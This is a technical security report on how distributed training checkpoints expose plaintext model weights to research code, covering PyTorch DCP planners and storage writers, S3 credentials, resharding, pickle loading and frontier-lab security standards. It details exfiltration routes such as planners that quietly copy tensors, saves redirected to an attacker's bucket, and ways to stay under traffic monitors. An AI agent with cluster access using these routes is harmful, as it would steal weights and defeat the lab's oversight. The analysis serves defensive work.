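# Saving and loading training checkpoints without exposing plaintext model weights to research code

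## What a checkpoint contains and who should not be able to read it

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of an AI training run, from which the run can resume after it stops. It consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model can do. The program that writes the checkpoint is usually the same Python program that researchers regularly edit, and it handles the weights in plaintext, a form that anyone can use without a decryption key. A laboratory that wants to keep its weights secret therefore has to decide how far to trust that program, and whether the program needs access to the weights in plaintext at all when it saves or loads them.

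### The contents and their size

At each training step, the job computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. An optimizer turns the gradients into updates, using extra numbers it keeps for each weight, called the optimizer state. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares. A job that resumed from the weights alone would have to rebuild these averages from scratch, so the checkpoint stores them too, along with small items such as the step counter and the position in the training data.

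Training runs save checkpoints often, mainly because machines fail. Usually every machine must finish a step before any can begin the next, so one failure stops them all. If each host (a server with several accelerator chips, which do the arithmetic) failed once every three years, a job on 1,024 hosts would have a failure about once a day and lose whatever it had computed since the last save. Researchers also use the intermediate checkpoints. Evaluation jobs load them to measure progress, and experiments branch from them, for instance to try two data mixtures from the same starting point. As a result, quite a few programs besides the one that wrote a checkpoint may read it.

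This report's running example is a model of 1 trillion parameters. That size is realistic, since Anthropic, in a paper on confidential inference, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. The job runs on 8,192 accelerators in 1,024 hosts of eight. Each accelerator has its own numbered process, called a rank. No accelerator could hold the whole state, so each group of 256 splits one full copy among its members, and the part that one rank holds or writes is its shard. The job has 32 such groups, and so 32 full copies of the model.

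| Part of the state | Bytes per parameter | Whole model | One rank's shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in bf16 (16-bit numbers) | 2 | 2 TB | 7.8 GB |
| Master copy of the weights in fp32 (32-bit numbers) | 4 | 4 TB | 15.6 GB |
| Adam's two averages in fp32 | 8 | 8 TB | 31.3 GB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB | 54.7 GB |

The job keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights because, in bf16, an update smaller than a few thousandths of a weight's value can be lost to rounding. It accumulates updates in the master copy and rounds the result to 16 bits for the most compute-intensive arithmetic. The checkpoint therefore contains the weights twice. A thief needs only 2 TB of the 14 TB to run the model, and protecting only the bf16 tensors would leave the more precise copy exposed.

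Those 2 TB are worth stealing because a thief could run the model without the computing power, data and algorithmic know-how needed to reproduce it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only enough hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which the report notes one might infer from the structure of the weights. A checkpoint makes that inference easier because it stores the state as a table from names to tensors (a state dict), and the names and shapes reveal much of the design.

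### The adversary and the weight enclave

How much protection a checkpoint needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then defined five security levels, each giving the protection needed against the matching class. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

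The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has begun writing requirements for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They may spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access that a state has built up over decades. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Its acknowledgments name security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement.

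Their main safeguard is the weight enclave, an isolated network within a single building that holds the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals all happen inside. The enclaves sit within a larger SL5 network, also cut off from the internet, where the rest of the laboratory's work is done. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights this way would take too long to be practical. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted physical media.

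Because of the cap, the checkpoint store has to sit inside the enclave with the accelerators, although the draft does not state this. If the example run saved every hour, it would produce about 31 gigabits per second on average, more than any useful cap would allow.

Only approved code may run inside an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues forbid everything by default and permit exceptions one by one. Each program must complete testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters. They ban interactive coding environments, the notebooks and consoles in which much research is done. They also require signatures for the small programs that run on the accelerators, and they ask for protection against attackers who combine harmless-looking operations to cause a leak.

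Research experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments in the wider SL5 network, where code may run without full human review. Thiergart and colleagues regard automated AI research as a primary use of that outer zone. They also regard a laboratory close to fully automating its research as a primary case for SL5 as a whole.

Training does not fit this division neatly. A training script needs the accelerators that hold the weights, so it belongs inside, but it is also the code researchers most want to change. A laboratory can require every edit to pass through testing and signing, which will slow the research, or it can find a way for unreviewed code to steer training and use checkpoints from outside. Signing also ensures only that the approved code is the code that runs, so its protection depends on how good the review was.

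### Why research code falls outside the trusted code base

The trusted code base is all the code that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. Security engineers try to keep it small and stable because someone has to review it closely, and again whenever it changes. Research code (training scripts, experiments and the libraries they depend on) is a poor candidate for inclusion, even if every researcher is honest and careful.

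Research code is hard to secure largely because it depends on so much other code. A script of a few hundred lines imports a machine-learning framework, a data loader and a logging client, and each of these imports more. Python sets no security boundary between modules in one process, so a library that draws progress charts can read the same tensors as the training loop. An attacker can therefore target the maintainer of a minor package instead of the laboratory's staff. RAND lists both deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain and the discovery of existing flaws in machine-learning software among its routes of attack. It would be optimistic to assume that every package could withstand an adversary with a thousand specialists and several years.

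Weights can also leak without an attack. A researcher debugging a numerical error may add a line that writes a layer's weights to a shared directory and forget to remove it. Researchers often try many changes in a day, and a review strict enough to catch every such line would take longer than most of the experiments.

AI systems now write much of this code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures are self-reported and cover Anthropic's whole codebase, not training scripts in particular. Anthropic also says that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but line count is still the relevant measure for security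 because reviewers have to read the lines. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

An automated reviewer already reads each proposed change there. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs were hard to catch, since the people who wrote and checked the code had missed all of them. Catching a third is therefore useful, but still far too few for a trusted code base.

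The same account describes Claude working directly on the training jobs. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of them, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to a debugging flag in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days. Laboratories will want more help of this kind, and an agent with such access may be very close to being able to read the weights.

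OpenAI strengthened its isolation requirements after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the stronger requirements cover any workload that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model, and software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. OpenAI was also removing shared services and reducing standing privileges in its research clusters. Many workloads for its most capable model stayed paused until staff could move them to the new environments.

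### Four routes by which weights can leave

Unreviewed code near a checkpoint can lead to the loss of the weights in four ways, and a measure that blocks one may not block the others.

Process memory is the most direct route to the weights. Code running in a process that holds plaintext weights can copy them, and so can anyone with enough control of the host to inspect that process. A single host in the example holds only 1/32 of the model, but the job starts the same script on every host, so a compromised library would be present at all 8,192 ranks and could reach the whole model.

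Storage credentials are the passwords, tokens or machine identities a process uses to read and write files. Code that obtains them can fetch checkpoints that its own process never loaded, including checkpoints from other runs if the credentials grant broad access. A copied token may also work from another machine until it expires or someone revokes it.

Stored files are exposed to people and programs that have no role in the training job, such as storage administrators, backup systems, or a colleague who copied a checkpoint to a convenient place for an evaluation. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to bypass a security system altogether, and frequent saving produces many copies. Saving hourly for thirty days produces 720 checkpoints, or about 10,000 TB, if nobody deletes any.

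Once checkpoint files are encrypted, the decryption keys must be protected too, because anyone with both the key and the encrypted file can read the weights. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so it fits in a log line or an error message and passes easily under a bandwidth cap designed to stop terabytes. A thief still needs the encrypted file, but a laboratory that relies on encryption will be tempted to store its files in less trusted places.

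Every remedy has to address all four. For instance, if the training process itself encrypts the files, its memory is as exposed as before.

### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories have published some of their controls, mostly those that govern employees and networks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party authorization, in which an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. This makes stealing one person's account much less useful. It is less effective for training jobs, which have to save checkpoints even when nobody is there to approve access and so presumably have standing permission. Anthropic does not say how it grants that permission.

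Anthropic's other distinctive control limits the rate at which data can leave the environments where weights reside. Because the model is large, a low limit makes stealing it slow. Transferring the example's 2 TB would take about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days at 10 megabits per second, with a good chance that somebody would notice. The limit works whether the thief came in through process memory, storage credentials or the files, because the weights must still be carried out. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and expected to reach sufficiently low rates only over time. Thiergart and colleagues, who rely on the same idea, add the condition that the model must be much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary.

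Anthropic also assumed weaker attackers than those in SL5. Its threat model included compromised software libraries but excluded state attackers and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. A researcher who runs training jobs seems to be such an insider.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes similar protections. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from several people and expires. Research workloads may contact only internet addresses on an approved list. Key management services hold credentials and release them only to authorized users and workloads. Some higher-risk tasks run in an extra layer of isolation. OpenAI writes that its weight protections "may include" the measures it lists, and it allows exceptions where research needs them, so the post is better evidence of the design than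 of what applied to any particular run.

The SL5 Task Force says on its mission page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at frontier laboratories does not reach SL5. It also thinks that, on the default path, the laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

No public document fully describes how a frontier laboratory saves and loads its checkpoints. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose which process writes the files, whose credentials it uses, where encryption happens or which jobs may read them. However, the public source code and documentation of open distributed training frameworks show where plaintext weights go when a job saves a checkpoint.

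## How a distributed save carries weights from accelerator to storage

PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) library saves models that span many processes. A researcher calls one function, `save`, with a state dict and a path. During that call, the weights pass through several Python components that users can replace, all of which run inside the training processes by default.

In the running example, each of the 32 groups of ranks holds the same full copy of the model, so only one group needs to save it. PyTorch's reference manual, *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), instructs users to save from a single group in such layouts. The 256 ranks in that group each write about 54.7 GB, normally to one file per rank. The other 7,936 ranks write nothing, but they hold the same weights in plaintext.

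The table lists the code that is meant to handle the weights at each step of one save. Any other package in the same process could also access them.

| Step | Where the plaintext is | Code that can read or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the state dict | Accelerator memory | Each component's own `state_dict` method |
| Plan the save on each rank | Accelerator memory | Planner |
| Combine the plans on rank 0 | Accelerator memory; the plans normally contain no weights | Planner |
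| Copy to the host | Accelerator memory and host memory | Planner, staging code, storage writer |
| Serialize | Host memory, first as tensors and then as bytes | Storage writer and any stream transforms |
| Write | Client buffers, the network and the store | Storage client and the store itself |
| Write the metadata file | Data files already in the store | Storage writer on rank 0 |

### Building the state dict and the plan

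DCP first goes through the objects the researcher passed in. If an object has its own `state_dict` method, DCP calls it and keeps the result. Debian's *state_dict_saver.py*, a copy of the saving code in PyTorch 2.6, shows that this step produces a shallow copy, meaning a new table that points to the existing tensors. The step need not duplicate any weights, but it runs whatever Python the method contains, and that code has access to the tensors.

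Custom `state_dict` methods like this are normal. Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues, in *[Distributed w/ TorchTitan] Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP*, describe the one that TorchTitan, PyTorch's demonstration code for training large language models, uses for its optimizer. A standard PyTorch optimizer identifies parameters by number, and two accelerators holding different layers may use the same number for different parameters. TorchTitan therefore wraps the optimizer in a small class whose `state_dict` method replaces the numbers with unique names. To do this, the class holds references to both the model and the optimizer. A reviewer could check those few lines quickly, but would have to check them again whenever a researcher added a new kind of state to the run.

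Next, an object called the planner makes a local plan for each rank, listing what it should write. The plan gives each tensor's name, shape and number format, and which part of the full tensor the rank holds. The ranks send their plans to a coordinator, rank 0 by default, which combines them into a global plan and sends each rank its part. Pasqualin and colleagues stress that the ranks exchange only metadata at this step, not tensors. Rank 0 therefore receives the layout of the whole model but no weights from the other ranks.

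That holds for the default planner, but a malicious custom planner could put pieces of the weights in the metadata. Each plan has a field for arbitrary extra data, and one of PyTorch's examples uses it to carry data from every rank into the checkpoint's metadata. A laboratory that wants to share metadata files more freely than checkpoints has to control which planner runs or check what the files contain.

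### From accelerator memory to a file

The storage writer object now fetches the tensors one by one through the planner's `resolve_data` method. In an ordinary save, it copies them to host memory only slightly ahead of writing them. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem* limits this lead to 10 MB by default, although one large tensor can exceed that. Host memory therefore holds only a small part of the shard at any moment.

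The drawback is that training has to wait for the storage system. Pasqualin and colleagues measured a delay of nearly 50 seconds per save with an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. In an asynchronous save, DCP first copies the whole shard to a buffer in host memory (staging), then writes it to storage while training continues. Pasqualin and colleagues report that staging typically takes a few seconds, while writing takes tens to hundreds of seconds. By default, another thread of the training process does the writing, though DCP can also use a separate process.

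Staging puts much more plaintext in host memory. In the example, each of the 32 hosts that save would hold a staged copy of about 437 GB. PyTorch also has an option to keep the buffer for the next save, which speeds up staging but leaves the last checkpoint's weights in memory between saves. A debugger attached to the process could read them. If the process crashed on a host configured to write full memory dumps, the weights could also end up in a dump file that nobody had planned to protect.

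The writer then serializes each tensor to bytes and adds them to the rank's file. An experimental feature lets users apply a transform that could compress or encrypt the bytes before they are written. PyTorch applies no transform by default, so the file contains plaintext.

When all ranks have finished writing, they report where each tensor is in their files. Rank 0 writes an index of these locations to a temporary file and renames it to `.metadata`, which marks the checkpoint as complete, but the data files contain readable weights well before then. If a save fails halfway, it can leave hundreds of gigabytes or more of data files in a directory with no `.metadata` file, and a cleanup script that looks only for complete checkpoints would miss these files.

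### What a custom planner or storage writer can do

PyTorch's developers expect users to write their own planners and recommend starting from the default one. One example in the PyTorch manual adds a prefix to every tensor's name, another converts tensors to 16-bit numbers before they are written to the file, and a third spreads the writing more evenly across ranks. DCP gives every planner the rank's entire state dict, although only the conversion example needs the weights themselves. Renaming needs only the tensors' names, and spreading the work needs only their sizes.

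This is more access than most researchers need, and DCP has no planner type with less. PyTorch's documentation describes the planner as an "access proxy to the state_dict" and says that changes made through it are visible to the whole process. A bug in a planner could therefore damage the live training run as well as the saved copy.

A modified planner could steal weights and leave few traces in the checkpoint. Its `resolve_data` method could send a copy of each tensor elsewhere and still return the correct tensor to the writer, so the checkpoint would load normally. PyTorch lets storage writers call the method as often as they need, so a large number of calls would not look suspicious either.

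A storage writer has equivalent access because DCP passes it the planner. Custom writers can be very short. The one in AWS's *Source code for s3torchconnector.dcp.s3_file_system* uses PyTorch's file writer but replaces the code that opens files with code that opens objects in S3, Amazon's object store.

Redirecting a save may not require new code. If the researcher does not specify a writer, DCP chooses one based on the path. Pasqualin and colleagues note that the path can refer to any storage system supported by fsspec, a Python library that gives many stores a common interface. Changing one line in a configuration file could send the checkpoint to a different store, provided that the process had credentials for it and the network allowed the connection. A reviewer looking for dangerous code might well overlook a changed path.

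A laboratory could ban custom planners and writers and require a fixed save path. This would prevent many accidents and make the code easier to review. It would not stop a compromised dependency, because Python lets any imported package replace another package's functions while the program runs. A compromised package could replace the default planner's `resolve_data` with its own version, or read the tensors directly from the model.

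### Sharded saves and full gathers

In DCP's usual method, each rank holds only its own shard. The older method collects the complete state on one rank, which writes it all to storage. Pasqualin and colleagues describe the older method as slow because it moves every tensor over the network and uses only one rank's connection to storage.

PyTorch still supports gathering the full state through an option called `full_state_dict`. If the researcher also asks for the tensors to go to host memory, rank 0 receives the full state and the other ranks receive an empty one. The example's 14 TB would exceed the memory of most servers, but the bf16 weights alone are 2 TB, which some large servers could hold. A thief would not need to hold all the weights at once, because the code could gather one layer, send it away, delete it and go on to the next.

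Sharded saving is still better for security, since a routine save never brings the whole model together in one process. But the training script controls whether to gather the shards. All the ranks in a group must take part in a gather, which is hardly an obstacle when they all run the same script.

The shards are stored in one directory with an index for combining them. PyTorch provides a function that converts such a directory into a single file, and recommends running it on only one rank. Anyone who can read the whole directory can therefore rebuild the model without using the training job, so the storage credentials are as sensitive as the accelerators' memory.

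### Storage clients and their credentials

A rank reads and writes storage through a storage client, which consists of a library and credentials. With a shared file system, the host typically mounts the remote storage so that it looks like a local directory. The training script opens a path, and the file system allows or denies access based on the user account running the process. There may be no password for an attacker to steal, but every package in the process has that account's access.

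Unix file permissions can allow a process to write a file but not read it. This offers little protection for checkpoints, because the account running the process usually owns the files it saves and can change their permissions to make them readable.

Clients access object stores such as S3 through network requests signed with a credential. AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch* lists several sources for that credential: a role attached to the machine, a credentials file in the user's home directory, or environment variables. Code in the training process can generally use credentials from any of these sources. Environment variables are especially easy to leak, since child processes inherit them by default and debugging tools often print them. A role is safer because it gives the machine temporary credentials instead of a permanent key, but a malicious package can request those credentials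 just as the storage client does.

S3 has separate permissions for reading and writing objects, so in principle a training job could write checkpoints that it cannot read back. The connector makes this harder because its last step is to rename the metadata file. According to AWS's *Renaming objects in directory buckets*, only one S3 storage class, S3 Express One Zone, supports renaming. The connector instead copies the file to its new name and deletes the original. For a copy, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* lists both the read permission, `s3:GetObject`, and the write permission, `s3:PutObject`.

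The save begins by checking for an existing checkpoint. Every rank sends a HEAD request, which asks for information about the metadata file without downloading it. In another S3-style object store, STACKIT's *Supported permissions in bucket policies for Object Storage* also places HEAD requests under the `s3:GetObject` permission. If the store refuses the request, the connector raises an error and the save stops before writing any data.

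A job with a write-only credential will therefore fail to save. Letting it read the whole directory would fix this, but would grant far more access than the save needs. The existence check and the rename involve only the metadata file and its temporary version, so a narrower policy could let the job read those two files but only write the data files. The job would also need permission to delete the temporary file, because the connector raises an error if that deletion fails. It would need permission to list the bucket (S3's top-level container for objects) too, because otherwise S3 refuses a HEAD request for a missing file instead of reporting that the file is missing, and the first check of a new save would fail. Under this policy, a compromised job could still overwrite good checkpoints, but code that stole the credential could not use it to download the data files.

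S3A, an S3 client for data-processing systems, also has trouble with partial permissions. Cloudera's *IAM Role Permissions for Working with S3* notes that AWS can grant write-only access to particular paths, but S3A supports only read-only or full access. Anything in between is likely to make operations fail partway through.

Training jobs also need to read checkpoints, because they load the latest one when they restart. Most setups give a job one role for its whole life, so that role must allow both reading and writing. For Amazon's managed training service, SageMaker, AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI training* says that creating a training job requires both read and write access. This is presumably partly because the jobs read their training data from S3, and that data may be stored separately from the checkpoints.

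A laboratory can avoid the broad role by separating saving from loading. The running job would get the narrower policy, limited to one directory, and a separate component with its own identity would read checkpoints at startup. Giving each run its own role would also prevent a compromised experiment from fetching the main model's checkpoints. Neither measure protects the plaintext already in the job's memory.

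S3's default encryption protects against somebody who steals a disk from Amazon's data center, but not against somebody with the job's credential. AWS's *Copying, moving, and renaming objects* states that every bucket encrypts its objects by default with keys that S3 manages. S3 encrypts the data after receiving it from the client and decrypts it for any caller with permission to read.

### Megatron-Core and Orbax

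Megatron-Core, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, builds on PyTorch's planners and file format but divides the work somewhat differently. Its *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.state_dict_saver* module splits a save into planning, writing and finalization, so that training can continue during the writing. If the model's layout has not changed, it can also reuse the plan from an earlier save and skip the exchange between ranks.

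Other processes can do the writing. NVIDIA's *Asynchronous FileSystemWriter Implementation*, which covers a writer of the same name and general design in a related NVIDIA package, describes functions that write preloaded data from several processes at once. The training code still has to build the state dict and prepare the data, so the training process handles as much plaintext as before, and the writer processes now handle it too.

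Orbax is the usual checkpoint library for JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing and machine learning. It also saves shards in parallel, and its asynchronous mode copies them to host memory before a background thread writes them. Handlers determine how Orbax saves each type of object, and users can supply their own, so custom code can intervene in a save much as it can through PyTorch's planners and writers. But JAX often runs a single process per host, especially on Google's TPU accelerators. In the example, this process would hold all eight of the host's shards, about 437 GB, whereas a PyTorch rank holds 54.7 GB.

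These differences affect speed and error recovery but hardly affect secrecy, so switching frameworks would mainly change which classes a reviewer has to read. In all three libraries, the training program itself hands over the tensors in plaintext, and researchers can insert their own Python into the save process.

### Why traffic volume cannot reveal a theft

Checkpoints also make it difficult to notice stolen weights on the network. Suppose that the example run saves its full 14 TB every 30 minutes. The average traffic is

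14 TB ÷ 1,800 seconds ≈ 7.8 GB per second,

or about 62 gigabits per second. The real traffic comes in bursts, because the ranks write quickly and then go back to training. Over a day the job makes 48 saves and sends 672 TB to storage.

A thief who wants the bf16 weights needs to move 2 TB, which is one-seventh of a single save and 0.3% of the day's traffic. At the average rate, this would take a little over four minutes. If the thief spread the transfer over a month, it would use less than 1 MB per second, about 0.01% of total traffic. Repeating one failed save could add up to 14 TB, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the theft would also go off for routine faults.

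A better monitor could compare the traffic with the expected size of each checkpoint, which the job can calculate in advance from its save plan. This would catch a crude theft that adds 2 TB to the normal saves. The monitor would need an exact record of every retry and a source for the expected size other than the training job, since a compromised job could report a false one. A thief could also keep the total unchanged by redirecting one scheduled save to another location, and people might not notice the missing checkpoint until they tried to load it.

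The laboratory also cannot identify theft by how much data is read from the store, because an evaluation job that loads the bf16 weights reads the same 2 TB that a thief would. To tell the two apart, the laboratory would have to know which job made the request and where the data went afterwards.

Checking the destination helps, but a network address alone doesn't identify whose storage is receiving the data on a public cloud service such as S3, where many customers share the same addresses. If a firewall permits all traffic to S3, malicious code can upload the weights to a bucket in the attacker's own account, and the connection will look much like a normal save. The laboratory also needs a control that checks which bucket or account each request refers to.

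All this assumes that the thief has to smuggle the weights along the storage path. If the store is outside the protected network, the job itself sends the weights out 48 times a day, and the thief needs only permission to read them there. A bandwidth limit on that path would be useless, since any limit that let the saves through would let 2 TB through in minutes. Encrypting the checkpoints first would protect the files while the keys stayed secret, but the thief could still send out a second copy encrypted with their own key over the same fast path, and a network monitor could not distinguish it from a real checkpoint.

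The checkpoint store belongs inside the protected network, next to the accelerators. Links to the outside then need to carry only small items such as logs, measurements and approved results, so the laboratory can limit their bandwidth so that sending 2 TB would take weeks.

S3 runs in Amazon's facilities, so a laboratory with an enclave confined to one building, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, would have to run its own storage there. Its backups and evaluation clusters would have to be there too. If an automatic process copies every checkpoint to a second site, the link to that site has to be fast enough for the saves, and limiting the speed of the other links no longer protects much. A laboratory that wants an off-site backup could send occasional checkpoints on the encrypted physical media that the draft SL5 standard requires for large transfers, though it would lose more work if the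 building burned down.

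## How loading exposes weights and admits foreign code

Loading a checkpoint puts plaintext weights into another process, along with bytes that some other program wrote. In PyTorch's default format, those bytes can include instructions that run code, so someone who alters a checkpoint may gain control of the process that loads it.

### The steps of a load

A job that resumes training first builds the model with its tensors allocated but without the trained values. It then calls DCP's `load` function with a path and a state dict that points to these tensors. DCP overwrites them in place:

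1. Every rank reads the `.metadata` file, which gives each tensor's name and shape, and the file and byte range that hold each saved piece.
2. Each rank's planner compares the saved pieces with the parts of the model that this rank will hold. It makes a list of reads. Each entry gives a position in the saved piece, a position in the new tensor, and a size.
3. The coordinator collects the lists and can change them, although PyTorch's default planner returns them as they were.
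4. The storage reader opens the files, finds each byte range, turns the bytes into a tensor in host memory, cuts out the part the rank needs and copies it into the model.
5. DCP passes the result to each component's own `load_state_dict` method, if it has one.

The loading job makes its own list of what to read. DCP doesn't check whether the job should receive a given tensor, so the only protection is the storage permission attached to the job's credential. PyTorch's `no_dist` option also allows a checkpoint to be loaded in a single process.

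### Resharding

The loading job often divides the model differently from the job that saved it, and converting between the two layouts is called resharding. Suppose four ranks each saved one row of a 4×4 matrix to a separate file, and two ranks now load the matrix. If each new rank takes two rows, the first reads files 0 and 1 and the second reads files 2 and 3. If they split the matrix by columns instead, each rank needs half of every file.

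| Saved file | Contents | New rank 0 keeps | New rank 1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| File 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| File 2 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10 | 11, 12 |
| File 3 | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 13, 14 | 15, 16 |

To get 11 and 12, new rank 1 has to skip two numbers in file 2, take the next two, and put them in the third row of its own half.

PyTorch 2.7's reader turns each saved piece into a whole tensor before cutting out the part it needs. With the column split, both new ranks therefore pass all sixteen numbers through host memory, one row at a time, although each keeps only eight. The reader would handle a large tensor saved in 256 pieces the same way. During a load, a rank's process can thus read weights outside its share of the model. If each file had its own encryption key, both ranks would need all four keys.

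Resharding is routine. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpoint system that ByteDance runs on a platform with tens of thousands of GPUs. Training jobs there change their layout when engineers remove faulty machines, when a job's allocation of GPUs changes, or when engineers lengthen the text a model can process at once. Later training stages and evaluations usually run on fewer GPUs than the original training. Wan and colleagues counted how often each kind of job needed resharding over six months and measured how long it took under their older method, which used a separate job for each conversion.

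| Reason for resharding | Cases in six months | Average time with a separate job |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 | 31 minutes |
| Moving to another training stage | 13,080 | 11 minutes |
| Evaluation | 19,844 | 10 minutes |

About 5% of the 34,794 cases came from resuming a pre-training run. The rest, roughly 180 a day, came from later training stages and evaluations. The platform trains text, image and video models, so these figures do not show how often people load any one frontier model. They also exclude loads that kept the same layout.

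The older method was slow and bad for security. Each conversion job downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result, which left another plaintext copy in storage. That copy fitted only one layout, so other jobs could not freely reuse it. Engineers also had to adapt the conversion script for each new case, and each adapted script was new code with access to a whole model. Running a separate job for each of the 34,794 cases would have taken about 6,600 hours in total.

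ByteCheckpoint instead reshards during the load, as DCP does, so it needs no extra copy or script. However, every evaluation job then needs permission to read the original checkpoint. This still seems safer, because a laboratory can list and restrict the readers of one directory more easily than it can find thousands of converted copies.

According to NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, Megatron-Core's default format for optimizer state saves and loads quickly but does not support resharding. A laboratory that expects to change its layout has to choose another format beforehand or write a conversion script later.

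ByteCheckpoint also reduces how much a restart reads from storage. With PyTorch's default planner, each of the 32 groups in the running example would read its own full copy of the state, or 448 TB in all. ByteCheckpoint divides the reading among the groups, and the ranks pass the tensors to one another over the accelerators' network, so only 14 TB would have to come from storage. To speed up loading, it downloads the files into shared memory on each host. Other processes can open shared memory if its file permissions allow, so a monitoring program under the same user account might be able to read the weights without accessing the training process.

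### Who reads checkpoints

Most programs that read a checkpoint need much less than its full contents.

| Reader | What it needs | Further exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed training run | The full state, 14 TB in the example | Every host holds plaintext again |
| Evaluation job | Usually the bf16 weights, 2 TB | Runs often, soon after each save |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | The weights, and sometimes optimizer state | Produces a new series of checkpoints |
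| Conversion or cleanup tool | Often the full state | Writes another copy |
| Person debugging a run | Anything from one tensor to the full state | May copy files to a local disk |

Most jobs that load a checkpoint don't need the optimizer state, so a laboratory might want to store it separately and give only the resuming run access to it. ByteCheckpoint's format would make this easy, because each rank writes its model state and optimizer state to different files. This would keep Adam's averages from jobs that don't need them, but those jobs would still receive the weights. The optimizer files also need protection as strict as the model files do, because Wan and colleagues count the 32-bit copy of the weights as part of the optimizer state.

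A job with read access can rebuild the whole model on far fewer machines than the 1,024 hosts that train it in the example. Two servers, each with eight 192 GB accelerators, could hold the 2 TB of bf16 weights in accelerator memory, and a thief could copy the weights without using any accelerators.

The copy can take only minutes. Wan and colleagues report reading a single file at 2–3 GB per second on servers with 200-gigabit network connections. At that speed, one machine could read 2 TB in 11 to 17 minutes. If it read several files at once and used its full network bandwidth, it would need about 80 seconds. Close monitoring of the training cluster would not reveal a copy made by a small evaluation machine elsewhere in the network.

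Access also tends to last longer than the need for it. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it is saved, and demand then falls sharply unless something goes wrong in training, such as a sudden rise in the model's error. ByteDance keeps every checkpoint for traceability and moves older ones to cheaper disks without changing their paths. A job that could read a new checkpoint can presumably still read it months later, unless someone changes the permissions.

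A laboratory could instead issue each evaluation job a credential that covers one checkpoint and expires when the job is due to finish. This would protect other checkpoints but not the one under evaluation. To protect that one too, the laboratory would have to keep the weights out of the evaluation code's process, for example by having a separate service load the model for the researcher.

### How a checkpoint can run code

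Loading a checkpoint can expose its weights. It also puts whoever loads it at risk because of pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` and `torch.load` use pickle by default.

A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and some of them import a function and call it. The format includes function calls because Python objects can belong to any class, and rebuilding one may require that class's code. Whoever writes the file can therefore choose which functions run when somebody else loads it.

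In a file made with `torch.save`, PyTorch pickles only the structure of the saved object and stores the numbers separately as raw data. The pickle is a small part of a large checkpoint, but it is the part that can carry harmful code, and once that code runs it has the same access as any other code in the process.

*BC-Breaking Change*, a notice from PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting malicious code into model checkpoints. The adversary in the draft SL5 standard has far more resources than an intern.

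This route also weakens the protection of giving training jobs write-only access to checkpoints. A compromised training job could save a malicious checkpoint, and when an evaluation job later loaded it, the code inside would run and could read anything the evaluation job can read.

The file may also come from outside the laboratory. For example, a researcher might download a public model to compare it with the laboratory's own and load both in the same job. If the public file contains malicious code, that code runs in a process that also holds the secret weights, so an attacker can reach them without breaking into the laboratory's checkpoint store.

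### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's main defense is a setting called `weights_only`. When it is on, `torch.load` does not import modules or functions named in the file, and it calls only classes and functions on an allow-list, such as those needed to rebuild tensors and ordered dictionaries. PyTorch turned the setting on by default in version 2.6, after warning users since version 2.4. Users have to turn it off to load files that contain whole model objects instead of state dicts.

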